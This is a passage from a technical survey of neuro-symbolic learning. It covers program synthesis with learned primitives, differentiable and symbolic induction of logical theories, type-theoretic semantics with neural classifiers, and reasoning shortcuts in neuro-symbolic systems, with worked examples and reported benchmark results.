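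In a second domain, the hidden operations multiply a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. After training on two-thirds of the combinations of up to three operations, NEO transferred 57.3% of new combinations but only 1.9% of programs with four to six operations. Sampling 1,024 programs for each pair raised the rate for these longer programs to 69.6%. NEO had evidently learned the primitives, and its main difficulty was choosing the right sequence, as it is for DreamCoder. NEO's advantage was smaller in a third domain, edits to small photographs. After training on two-thirds of the combinations, its average pixel error on new ones was 0.09, against 0.15 to 0.18 for the alternatives.

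A harder benchmark from the same group suggests that these results do not yet extend far. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek et al., 2026) uses coloured shapes on a 15 × 15 grid and has eight levels with increasingly long programs. A learner sees 250,000 before-and-after pairs at each level and must solve 80% of the test tasks to continue. With one object, NEO passed the first level but not the second, and with two or three objects it failed the first. None of the other trained methods passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that had not trained on the pairs, also failed it, scoring between 51% and 64%.

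On one-step tasks with two objects, NEO made the right change to the wrong object in about 25% of cases. Its codes represent the change to make, but it has no separate, reusable rule for choosing which object to change.

### Whether neural primitives are explicit

A NEO program is explicit in that it is a short list of codes that a person can read, shorten, rearrange and run on a new input. But the codes have no written definitions. "Code 4" means whatever the second network does when it receives code 4. In DreamCoder, by contrast, a person can read the definition of *map* and trace every function it uses down to primitives with a fixed meaning.

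Baek and colleagues tested what each code did by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the true list of operations. Without such a list, as in a domain people did not understand, they would have to guess each code's meaning from its effects, as they do now with the parts of any network. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that training for reconstruction does not guarantee primitives that match human concepts or real causes. In the later benchmark, they also found that the same code sometimes had inconsistent effects, which could not happen with a defined function.

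Types also add little here, because every code takes a state and returns a state, so all programs are well typed and a type checker would reject none of them. This is true of NEO but not of neural primitives in general. An earlier system gave its neural functions types and combined them with ordinary typed operators. On the task of finding the lowest-weight path through a grid of images, it produced a program with the structure of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for such problems, with a trained network approximating one of the steps. A reader can recognise the algorithm and see which step remains opaque.

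I therefore count such programs as explicit in how they combine operations, but not in what the operations are. This still makes extraction easier, because four small functions are easier to understand than one large network. On a grid with a single object, a person could test each code on every position. This is impossible for edits to photographs, where someone would have to recover a rule for each code from the trained weights.

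### How much the starting language contributes

Critics of program synthesis argue that people do much of the learner's work in advance by choosing its primitives and types. DreamCoder's starting language for lists included *map*, *fold* (which combines the items of a list into one result), arithmetic, and tests for square and prime numbers. People also chose the training tasks, which had to belong to one domain and range from easy to hard so that solutions to the easy ones would help with the harder ones.

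These choices affect what the learner concludes, as well as how fast it learns. Suppose in the examples, 3, 5 and 7 stay on a list and 4 and 8 are removed. If the language has a test for primes, the shortest explanation is a single call to it, and the program will remove 9. If the language has only remainders and equality, the shortest explanation is probably "odd", and the program will keep 9. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the designer's choice of language.

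*BabyTheorist* provides the clearest evidence for the criticism. When Baek and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner the true primitives and a way to run them, it passed all eight levels of the simplest mode, whereas NEO, which had to discover its primitives, stopped at the second. The comparison is not a fair contest between methods, as they point out, but it suggests that finding the operations was most of the problem in that mode. With three objects and more ways to select among them, the task stayed hard even for the learner with the primitives.

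One reply to the critics is that the starting language solves very little without learning. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the text-editing problems before learning, and the starting language in Grand and colleagues' experiment solved 0.9% of the drawing tasks. These results show that good primitives are not sufficient, but the critics claim only that they are necessary.

A better reply is an experiment in which Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder little more than recursion, conditionals, addition, subtraction and the basic list operations of Lisp, a programming language from 1959. It solved all 20 introductory programming problems in about five days on 64 processors. It added *fold* and its counterpart *unfold*, which builds a list from a starting value, to its library, and defined *map* and the other list functions in terms of these two. The simpler system that DreamCoder was based on, given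 the same primitives and problems, did not find this structure and failed the harder problems. So the result depended on the method of compression as well as the designers' choices. However, the experiment used about a year of processor time to learn 11 functions, and people had selected problems for which those functions are useful.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Ellis and colleagues go further and reject learning from scratch as a goal. They argue that children start with some understanding of objects, agents and space, and that a machine should likewise start with general tools such as loops, functions that take other functions, and types. This is sensible for building a useful system, and it helps with extraction, since people can read DreamCoder's library by tracing every definition back to terms they already knew. But it limits what people can learn about the data from the library,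 which is a compact description relative to one starting language. A different language might have produced different concepts.

Initial design choices can also prevent a system from learning some structure. The supplement to *ShapeCoder*, a system for learning programs that describe shapes, argues that DreamCoder treats continuous quantities as discrete choices in its visual domains and has no mechanism for reasoning about how those quantities relate. The parts of a manufactured object often have to line up, so these relationships are much of the structure a learner should find.

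The criticism is strongest for types, because DreamCoder does not learn new ones. In the physics domain, it found the dot product and the inverse-square pattern in Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. But it represents vectors as lists of numbers, so its type checker would accept a program that added a force to a velocity. A physicist would want separate types for the two. Ellis and colleagues describe learning data types as part of an open problem.

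## Inferring logical theories from observations

DreamCoder can define new functions but not new types, whereas a learner that builds logical theories can introduce predicates, objects and sometimes types that appear nowhere in its data. A theory here is a set of facts and if-then rules, and it accounts for an observation if the observation follows from them.

Inductive logic programming is the standard form of the task. The learner receives background facts and both positive and negative examples of a predicate. It looks for Horn clauses that, together with the facts, entail every positive example and no negative one. Traditional systems treat this as a strict requirement, so a single mislabelled example can rule out the correct clauses.

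### Rules with weights

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, replaced the strict requirement with a loss to minimise. Their system, ∂ILP, gives weights to candidate rules and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, as in training a neural network.

One of their examples has four objects and three facts: p(a, b), p(b, c) and p(c, d). We can read p as "is a parent of". The learner has to define q, "is an ancestor of", from six positive examples, such as q(a, d), and ten negative ones. A person supplies two templates that limit the form of the rules. The first template allows only p in the conditions and generates 8 candidate rules. The second requires q itself among the conditions, allows one extra variable and generates 58. The correct definition takes one rule from each template:

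q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y)

q(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)

∂ILP stores a weight for each of the 8 × 58 = 464 pairs of rules and converts the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws conclusions in steps, using truth values between 0 and 1. A rule's conclusion gets the product of the values of its two conditions, or the largest such product if several choices of Z support it. ∂ILP then averages the conclusions of all the pairs, weighted by their probabilities. If a statement had the value x before the step and the average is y, its new value is x + y − xy.

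Suppose the correct pair has probability w, and the rest is on a pair with the same first rule but a useless second one. After one step, q(a, b), q(b, c) and q(c, d) all have value 1. After two steps, q(b, d) has value w, since only the correct pair supports it. After three steps, q(a, d) has value w², which is 0.49 if w is 0.7, although the label is 1. The loss for this example is −log w², which falls as w rises, so gradient descent moves probability towards the correct pair. When training ends, ∂ILP outputs every rule whose probability is above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette chose arbitrarily.

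This takes a lot of memory, because the system computes a value for every possible statement under every pair of rules. Evans and Grefenstette's formulas give about 276,000 numbers for the ancestor example. With 100 objects instead of four, it would need about 2.8 billion, since the largest term grows with the cube of the number of objects. They therefore left out predicates with more than two arguments, as well as the larger standard datasets. They had first tried giving each rule its own weight, which needs much less memory, but that version got stuck in poor solutions on the harder tasks.

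On 20 small tasks, ∂ILP found a correct program for every task in at least some runs. Metagol, a leading symbolic system, solved 17 within the 24-hour limit. ∂ILP's success depended on its random starting weights. Every run learned to tell whether two points in a graph are connected, but only 10% of runs learned to tell whether a number is divisible by 3. A user can repeat the training and keep the run with the lowest loss. Choosing a run this way is safer than with an ordinary network, because the rules contain only variables and so cannot memorise individual examples. ∂ILP also tolerated errors in the data. With 10% of the labels swapped, its mean squared test error was at most 0.005 on five of six tasks.

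The designer has to supply the templates, as with DreamCoder's starting language, and Evans and Grefenstette consider this need the key weakness of the field. They could avoid writing templates by hand only by trying large numbers of them on a computing cluster. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replace the templates with trainable operators that select a rule's conditions. They report much better rule extraction than earlier differentiable methods when some labels are wrong.

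### The Apperception Engine

∂ILP still needs someone to choose a predicate and label examples of it. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, removed that requirement. Their Apperception Engine receives a sequence of sensor readings, some of them missing, and constructs a theory with four parts:

- a type signature, which lists the types, objects and predicates and determines which predicates apply to which objects
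- initial conditions, which are the facts at the first moment
- rules, which are either static (if this holds now, so does that) or causal (if this holds now, that holds at the next moment)
- constraints, such as "every sensor is either on or off, and never both"

A fact persists from one moment to the next unless a new fact conflicts with it under the constraints. The theory therefore generates a complete history, which must include every reading.

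Their running example has two sensors.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds a third, unobserved sensor c and arranges the three in a ring. At each moment, b takes the value that a had the moment before, c takes b's previous value, and a takes c's. If a and b start on and c starts off, the theory reproduces every reading in the table. It also fills in the missing readings, with a and b both on at moments 1 and 10, a off at moment 5, and b off at moment 9.

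The engine prefers the smallest theory, measured by the number of initial facts plus conditions and conclusions in the rules. The ring theory has six initial facts and two rules with three parts each, so its size is 12. A theory without the third sensor, in which a and b each cycle through three internal states, has size 16. Another theory, of size 17, introduces a new type, "cell", and explains the readings by sensors moving across black and white cells.

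All three theories fit the readings perfectly, so the choice between them depends on how the engine counts and on the starting vocabulary. Evans and colleagues ran the engine on this sequence with a vocabulary that included a grid containing the sensors. The engine first found a theory with two internal states and later one with a third sensor. Each comes to 15 by the same count, so the count is no longer a reason to prefer the unobserved object.

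The engine accepts a theory only if it fits the readings and meets four other conditions, which Evans and colleagues call the conditions of unity. A chain of relations has to connect every pair of objects, every predicate has to appear in some constraint, each moment has to satisfy all the constraints, and causal rules have to lead from each moment to the next. Switching off any one of them made the engine noticeably less accurate. A person also has to supply the constraints on the observed predicates. Without the rule that a sensor cannot be both on and off, a theory in which every sensor is always both would fit any sequence of readings.

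The search tries larger and larger vocabularies, adding types, objects, predicates and variables. For each vocabulary, a general-purpose logic solver looks for the simplest theory. Type checking keeps the search manageable by excluding ill-typed facts and rules, but the number of ways to assign objects to variables still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on five families of tasks, with a limit of four hours per task. In the first four families, it had to predict the final moment of a sequence. In the fifth, it had to work out the positions of objects while they were out of sight. A task counted as solved only if the engine got every missing value right.

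| Task family | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata: 11 cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences like those in intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors on the same cells | 20 | 85.0% |
| Moving objects that sometimes block each other from view | 20 | 90.0% |

The cellular automata are the most impressive case because the engine was not told which cells were neighbours. For one automaton, it invented a relation that put the 11 cells in their correct order, then described the automaton's behaviour in two rules. The engine also found the pattern in the letter sequence *b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b*, which repeats *b*, the next letter of the alphabet, and *b*. The only special knowledge it had for the letter-sequence tasks was the order of the alphabet. Evans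 and colleagues describe its performance on these tasks as human-level, citing earlier results from 25 students.

The engine did much better than the neural network baselines, but those networks trained only on the same short sequence as the engine, typically under 300 bits. The comparison therefore shows how much the engine's built-in assumptions help when data are scarce. A network trained on thousands of similar sequences might do far better.

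In all seven failures on cellular automata, the engine found a theory that fitted every reading and satisfied the conditions of unity but made a wrong prediction. The same happened with three of the letter sequences. As with Gold's theorem, the data did not distinguish the right candidate from the wrong ones, and the simplest candidate was sometimes wrong.

The 2019 engine also assumes that someone has turned the sensor input into symbols such as "on" and "off". In 2021 Evans and several new co-authors published a version that starts from raw input. They encoded a small neural network with binary weights in the same logic program as the theory, so a single run of the solver chooses both the network's weights and the theory's rules. The constraints on the theory then help to decide which categories the network should recognise. Learning both at once can lead the network to give a symbol the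 wrong meaning while the rules still produce the right answers. This happened in an experiment with ∂ILP, where a network learned to read images of the digit n as 9 − n.

### Theories behind sentences

*Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2021) presents the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model (PWM), which infers a theory from written sentences. In this model, text is produced in three stages. The first generates a theory, a set of axioms in higher-order logic, which can express much more than Horn clauses. The second generates a proof from those axioms for each sentence, and the proof's conclusion is the sentence's meaning. In the third, a grammar turns that meaning into words. PWM is given only the words and must infer the proofs and the theory from them.

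Saparov and Mitchell illustrate this with the sentence "Bob is a mammal". A parser first converts it into a logical statement that something named Bob is a mammal. PWM then needs axioms that prove the statement. It could simply adopt the statement as an axiom, which gives a one-line proof. It could also adopt two axioms, "Bob is a cat" and "every cat is a mammal", and derive the statement from them. Both theories entail the sentence, so PWM compares their probabilities:

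P(theory) × P(proof of sentence 1 | theory) × P(proof of sentence 2 | theory) × …

The first factor favours small theories and the others favour short proofs. For a single sentence, the direct axiom is the more probable explanation. Suppose PWM is given that several animals are cats and that each is a mammal. As an invented example, let each separate "is a mammal" axiom multiply the theory's probability by 1/100, and let the general rule multiply it by 1/100,000. With two cats, the separate axioms are more probable, at 1/10,000. With three, their probability falls to 1/1,000,000, and the rule becomes the better explanation, provided that its longer proofs do not lower its probability too much. The rule also implies that any other cat is a mammal.

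PWM cannot compare all possible theories, so it searches by making random changes to a theory. One kind of change replaces an axiom such as "Bob is a mammal" with an application of a general rule, and another does the reverse. PWM is more likely to accept a change that raises the overall probability, but it sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape from poor theories. This search is easier than ordinary theorem proving because PWM can add an axiom whenever a proof needs one, as long as the theory remains consistent.

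Saparov and Mitchell tested PWM on two sets of questions without training it on either. The first was part of ProofWriter, a collection of short artificial texts about birds and electrical circuits. PWM answered all 5,270 questions correctly when it used intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. It scored 93.4% with classical logic, which does make that assumption. Two systems built on a language model scored 92.0% and 98.8% after training on other parts of ProofWriter.

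The gap between PWM's two scores comes from the dataset's answer key. One text says that a circuit is complete if it has a switch and the switch is on, that it is also complete if it has no switch, and that the switch is on. In classical logic the circuit must be complete, since it either has a switch or does not. The official answer is "unknown" because the dataset's creators used intuitionistic logic. The choice of formal language can change which conclusions count as correct, even when the learner has understood every sentence.

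The second set, FictionalGeoQA, has 600 questions about invented places. Its sentences are more natural, and many come from Simple English Wikipedia. One question, for example, gives the lengths of three rivers and a rule that rivers under 400 kilometres are not major, then asks which of the rivers are not major. PWM answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. UnifiedQA, a question-answering system built on language models, scored 33.8%, and combinations of a parser with a standard theorem prover scored at most 9.7%. PWM got none of the 30 counting questions right. Its parser could not handle about a fifth of the dataset, because Saparov and Mitchell wrote the grammar rules by hand and did not cover every construction.

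UnifiedQA is far weaker than today's language models, so these scores are no longer a reason to prefer PWM for answering questions. PWM's lasting advantage is that a person can read the axioms and proofs behind each answer. However, it has worked only on short texts, the longest with a little over 100 sentences. Saparov and Mitchell identify two obstacles to handling longer texts: PWM checks each new axiom for consistency with the whole theory, and its random changes don't depend on the question it is answering.

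### Statistics of known theories

The systems described so far use data to choose a theory. In *The latent space of equational theories*, Berlioz and Melliès (2026) instead start with theories whose logical relations are already known and examine whether simple statistics reflect those relations.

The theories that Berlioz and Melliès study are equations about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ⋄ that combines any two elements into a third, with no further requirements. There are 4,694 equations that use the operation at most four times, including the commutative law x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories project to determine which of these equations imply which others. Its contributors used Lean to settle all 22 million ordered pairs and found that about 37% are implications. Berlioz and Melliès took these results as given and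 did not extract any implications from their own statistics.

For the statistics, they generated random magmas, typically 1,000 at a time with 4 to 16 elements each, and measured how often each equation holds in each magma. Consider a magma with elements 0 and 1 in which x ⋄ y is always y. The commutative law holds when x and y are equal and fails when they differ, so it holds for two of the four choices of x and y and scores 0.5. The associative law holds for every choice of elements and scores 1. Each equation's scores across all the magmas form a list, which principal component analysis, a standard technique, reduces to three coordinates, so that every equation becomes a point in space.

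Berlioz and Melliès then drew the known implications as arrows between the points. Most arrows point in a similar direction, towards equations that hold more often on average. Arrows between similar pairs of equations are often nearly parallel. Equations that imply each other lie close together, at an average distance of 0.69, compared with 5.29 for one-way implications that do not pass through an intermediate equation.

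Part of this pattern is unsurprising. The equation x = y implies every other equation and holds for only one in N choices of x and y in a magma with N elements. The equation x = x follows from every other equation and always holds. The two ends of the graph therefore have to lie far apart, with the arrows leading from one to the other. The pattern between them is a real finding, because an implication concerns only magmas in which an equation holds for every choice of values, but most of the scores are fractions. However, Berlioz and Melliès judge the overall direction from a picture and don't count how many arrows follow it.

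The result about distances is weaker than it looks, because about 90% of the equivalent pairs come from a single class. This class contains the 1,496 equations that the project found to be equivalent to x = y, all of which force a magma to have only one element. The average of 0.69 therefore reveals little about the other classes. An equation's position also depends on how it is written. The space groups together equations with the same number of operations on each side, and two equivalent equations can have different scores in the same magma.

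A stronger test would hide some of the known implications and try to predict them from the positions of the equations. Berlioz and Melliès suggest a similar test, adding the positions to the input of a neural network from the Equational Theories project to see whether it improves. Even a very accurate predictor would not provide proofs, and some implications cannot be decided from any sample of finite magmas. For example, the project's contributors named two of the equations the Asterix law and the Obelix law. Every finite magma that satisfies the Asterix law also satisfies the Obelix law, but the implication is false because some infinite magma satisfies only the first.

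## Combining neural classifiers with a type theory

A designer can write the type theory by hand and leave only the meanings of its basic predicates to be learned. The theory determines how *boy* and *smiles* combine into a sentence, and a classifier determines which situations contain a boy. The rules are explicit from the start, so nobody has to extract them. The open question is whether each classifier has learned the predicate it is named after.

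### Type judgements with probabilities

In ordinary type theory, an object either has a type or does not. Cooper, Dobnik and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Type Theory and Natural Language Semantics*, instead give each judgement a probability. They start from type theory with records, where a record is a set of labelled fields and a record type gives a type for each field. The type for "a boy smiles" has three fields:

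x : Ind

c₁ : boy(x)

c₂ : smile(x)

Ind is the type of individuals. The other two fields have dependent types, because their types depend on the individual in the first field. The sentence is true if some situation has this record type.

The probability of a sentence comes from the probabilities of particular situations. Suppose three situations might show Kim smiling, with independent probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The chance that none of them does is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, so "Kim smiles" has a probability of 0.874. Generalisations get lower probabilities because they must hold in every case. The claim that thunder follows every flash of lightning is a function type, and its probability is the product of the probabilities for each flash. If each flash independently has a probability of 0.95, the claim has a probability of about 0.6 for ten flashes and less than 0.01 for 100.

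An agent learns from its earlier judgements, which it keeps in memory. To estimate how likely a boy is to smile, it adds up the probabilities it gave to "a boy is smiling" and divides by the sum of those it gave to "there is a boy". In Cooper and colleagues' example, the agent has judged five situations to contain a boy, each with probability 0.7, and three of them to contain a smiling boy, with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5:

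p(smile | boy) = (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5) / (5 × 0.7) = 1.7 / 3.5 ≈ 0.486

Suppose it then sees a sixth situation and gives "boy" 0.9 and "smiling boy" 0.8. The new estimate is (1.7 + 0.8) / (3.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.568.

The formula above gives a probability of 0 to any combination the agent has never seen, because the numerator is 0. According to Cooper and colleagues, an agent that has seen boys and has seen other people smile, but has never seen a smiling boy, can still assign a probability to "a boy smiles". To get a nonzero probability, the agent would need a further assumption, such as that being a boy and smiling are independent.

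Cooper and colleagues describe their account of learning as schematic. It covers only an extension of the naive Bayes classifier, which treats all pieces of evidence as independent, and it assumes the agent already knows which evidence matters. They did not test any of it on data.

### Neural DTS

In dependent type semantics (DTS), the meaning of a sentence is the type of its proofs, so "Rex is a dog" means the type dog(Rex). DTS can therefore distinguish sentences that have the same truth conditions, such as "Some student did not show up" and "Not every student showed up". Only the first can be followed by "They must have overslept". In DTS, the difference comes from the structure of the proofs, since a proof of the first sentence includes a particular student for *they* to refer to.

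Bekki, Tanaka and Takahashi, in *Learning Knowledge with Neural DTS*, proposed in 2022 a way to train a version of DTS whose predicates are neural classifiers. The network joins a vector for the entity to a vector for the predicate, passes them through a hidden layer and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The classifier for *dog* then compares this number with a threshold:

pred(Rex, dog) ≥ threshold

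Martin-Löf's type theory can define real numbers and functions on them, so this inequality is a type and can replace dog(Rex). A proof that Rex is a dog becomes a proof that one number is at least as large as another. Bekki and colleagues leave open what this change means for a theory that identifies meanings with proofs.

Training starts from texts that are assumed to be correct. A parser analyses each sentence using a categorial grammar, and the semantic rules turn the result into a DTS type. The following steps then repeat:

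1. The proof system derives simple positive facts from the texts. To save time, it uses only rules that take formulas apart, such as the one that derives A from "A and B".
2. The algorithm picks an equal number of other entity–predicate pairs at random and treats them as false.
3. It adds up (1 − pred)² over the positive facts and pred² over the negative ones.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce this sum.

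Suppose the text is "Rex is a dog and Rex is hungry. Felix is not a dog." The positive facts are dog(Rex) and hungry(Rex). With only these two entities and two predicates, the negative facts have to be dog(Felix) and hungry(Felix). The text supports treating dog(Felix) as false, but it gives no information about hungry(Felix). Random sampling therefore trains the network to treat whatever a text leaves out as false. Bekki and colleagues don't discuss how much harm this would do.

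Using proofs limits the positive facts to those that follow from the text, so "If Felix is a dog, Felix is hungry" contributes neither dog(Felix) nor hungry(Felix). A learner that only counted words would associate Felix with both predicates.

The parsers and the software for type checking and proof search in DTS already existed, but Bekki and colleagues had not implemented the learning algorithm, so there are no results to assess. They expected problems from parsing errors, ambiguous predicates and large numbers of entities. They also could not guarantee that training would converge, because the proof system regenerates the training facts in every round.

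### Neural proof nets

A network can also work at an earlier stage and find the proof that gives a sentence its structure. *Neural Proof Nets* (Kogkalidis, Moortgat and Moot, 2020) does this in linear logic, where a proof uses each assumption exactly once, as a reading of a sentence uses each word once. An expression of type A ⊸ B consumes an A and produces a B.

In *Mary sees John*, the network should give *Mary* and *John* the type np and *sees* the type np ⊸ np ⊸ s. The two names each supply an np, and the verb needs two. A proof matches every supply with a need, and a proof net is the graph of these links. Two matchings are possible here. One gives the lambda term (*sees John*) *Mary*, in which Mary sees John, and the other gives (*sees Mary*) *John*, in which John sees Mary. The types don't specify which side of the verb each argument is on, so the logic allows both matchings, and the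 network has to learn to use the sentence to choose the correct one.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a matching gradually, because each pair is either matched or not. Kogkalidis and colleagues therefore use a Sinkhorn network, which starts with a table of positive scores and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. Suppose the scores for *Mary* as subject and object are 4 and 1, and those for *John* are 1 and 1. Rescaling converges to 2/3 and 1/3 for *Mary*, and 1/3 and 2/3 for *John*. *John*'s scores were equal at first, but *Mary* scores higher as subject and each column must add up to 1, so *John* ends up with a higher value as object. Training can then raise the 2/3 towards 1.

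Kogkalidis and colleagues tested the parser on Æthel, a dataset of written Dutch sentences with their derivations. The parser turned up to 70% of the sentences into the correct proof and lambda term. A checker could catch some of its errors, such as a matching that links a word's output to its own input. But the checker would accept "John sees Mary" as a reading of *Mary sees John*, because that proof is valid too. *Perspectives on neural proof nets* (2022) proposes generating the graph first, in a way that guarantees it corresponds to a lambda term, and then labelling its parts. This would rule out malformed proofs, but the parser could still produce a valid proof of the wrong reading.

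The parser learns from complete derivations, which are the kind of detailed annotation that raw text lacks.

### How a classifier can be wrong and fit every label

Labels for basic predicates take a lot of work to collect, so many systems that combine classifiers with fixed rules train only on the final answer. Suppose a network reads two images of bits, a fixed rule computes their XOR (1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match), and only the XOR has a label. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 0) into (1, 1). Flipping both bits never changes their XOR, so this network fits every label.

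This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong meaning for a learned predicate that still satisfies all the rules and labels. More images of the same kind will not reveal it. Type checking will not reveal it either, because a misread bit still has the correct type. The ∂ILP network that classified the digit n as 9 − n had learned a shortcut of this kind.

The error is harmless if people only want XORs, but it matters if they read the predicates as explanations or reuse them for something else. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two alike, so a classifier can confuse them and still make every decision correctly. If engineers then move the classifier to an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might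 drive at pedestrians. They could also give a valid proof that the car stops whenever *pedestrian* is true, even though the predicate might be detecting red lights.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues worked out when such errors are possible. They assume that each input has definite true values for its predicates and that these values determine the label. Let g be the true values, α(g) the values the classifier reads, and β the fixed rule. The classifier fits every label if

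β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always passes this test. Every other α that passes is a shortcut.

For the XOR of two bits, α maps each of the four pairs to one of the four pairs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To keep the label correct, α must map each pair to one with the same XOR, which leaves two choices per pair and 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the classifier has to read each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is the swap. The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the size of the task. For the XOR of three bits, four triples share each label, so a classifier that reads all three bits together has 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts.

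The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations that appear in training, the training objective and the readings the network can represent. It does not depend on whether the system reasons with probabilities or fuzzy logic, as long as the rule gives the same answers for definite inputs. Measuring more accurately whether the network obeys the rules would not reduce the number either, because a shortcut satisfies the rules completely. For example, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, proved for propositional specifications that a loss derived from their logic tracks how well a network satisfies the specification, but such a loss would not penalise a shortcut.

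*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes a theorem showing that if no shortcut of this kind exists, any system that fits the labels perfectly must have the right predicates. The theorem requires that a system cannot gain by splitting its probability between readings that lead to different labels, which holds for the standard probabilistic methods.

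A simpler test applies to real training, which is finite and imperfect, if one classifier reads each of the k inputs separately. A rule passes if, when all k inputs have the same value, different values always produce different labels. Addition passes, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. XOR fails, since 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. When a rule passes, the error rate on the predicates is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on the labels. With two inputs, the label error rate may therefore have to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the predicate error rate by a factor of 10.

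### What the remedies cost

Applying the counting formula to the XOR of two bits shows how much each remedy achieves.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Shortcuts if the network reads both bits together | Shortcuts if it reads each bit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 | 1 |
| Require the bits to be enough to reconstruct the images | A second network, but no labels | 3 | 1 |
| Label the AND of the bits as well | A second label per example | 3 | 0 |
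| Label the bits themselves for one of the four pairs | Labels for one combination | 7 | 0 |
| Label the bits themselves for all four pairs | Labels for every combination | 0 | 0 |

Reconstruction prevents the network from merging different inputs, but it does not prevent swaps, because they lose no information. Labelling the bits directly always works if the labels cover every combination, but k bits have 2ᵏ combinations. Reading each bit separately reduces the requirement to one labelled combination. This is possible only when the input divides into separate objects, which is easy for two digits but hard for a street scene.

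Marconato and colleagues tested this on three standard systems: DeepProbLog (which uses probabilistic logic), the Semantic Loss (which penalises outputs that break the rules) and Logic Tensor Networks (which use fuzzy logic). The tasks were the XOR of three bits and the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. Among models that fit the labels almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut. None had learned one when the networks read each input separately. The swap is not a shortcut for three bits, since flipping all three changes the XOR.

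Reading the two digits separately was not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, all of them with both digits even or both odd. The table gives F₁ scores out of 100, first for the sums and then for the digits.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| With some digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
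| With digit labels and a reward for using all digits equally | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| With reconstruction as well | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The model trained with the Semantic Loss got over 99% of the sums right while misclassifying almost every digit, so high accuracy on the final answer does not show that a model has learned the intended predicates. No single remedy was enough to fix this problem.

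Adding a second task can provide information with less effort than labelling the predicates. When Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on both the sum and the product of a few digit pairs, the digit scores rose to at least 98, compared with about 0 for the sum alone. But the choice of examples matters. The overview by Marconato and colleagues states that labelling both the sum and the product of just two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, leaves only the correct reading. This is a mistake, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Adding the pair 4 with 3 would fix this.

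Real scenes are harder. On a driving dataset with 21 predicates, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the car's actions and 39.4 on the predicates. Adding labels for the predicates raised the predicate score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, especially those relevant to turning left.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Direct labels are the most reliable remedy for shortcuts, so recent work tries to reduce the number needed. One method labels a few typical examples of each predicate and classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. In theory, one labelled example per predicate can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the predicates form separate clusters. In the tests that Marconato and colleagues summarise, the method eliminated shortcuts on arithmetic and simple visual puzzles, but not on driving scenes. Asking a large pretrained model for the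 labels takes even less human effort, but studies from 2025 found that such models get even some basic visual concepts wrong.

Another approach is to identify the uncertain predicates and use the labels on them. The *bears* method trains five to ten classifiers and pushes them toward different readings. If they all fit the final labels but disagree about *pedestrian*, the final labels do not determine what that predicate means. A single ordinary network usually can't represent this uncertainty. For the image pair (1, 0), it should give half its probability to (1, 0) and half to (0, 1). But most systems predict each bit independently, and two independent 50% chances put a quarter of the probability on each of the four pairs. The XOR is then right only half the time, so training pushes the network to be confident in one reading, which may be the wrong one. A 2025 proof extends this point to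 most rules, and a 2026 method based on diffusion models avoids the problem with a single network.

A designer can also check a task for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint problem and add constraints until only the intended reading is left. They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest set of extra constraints is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every task. Their repair algorithm needs at most one round per alternative reading, which is a weak guarantee for a task with thousands of alternatives. They tested the approach on eight benchmark domains.

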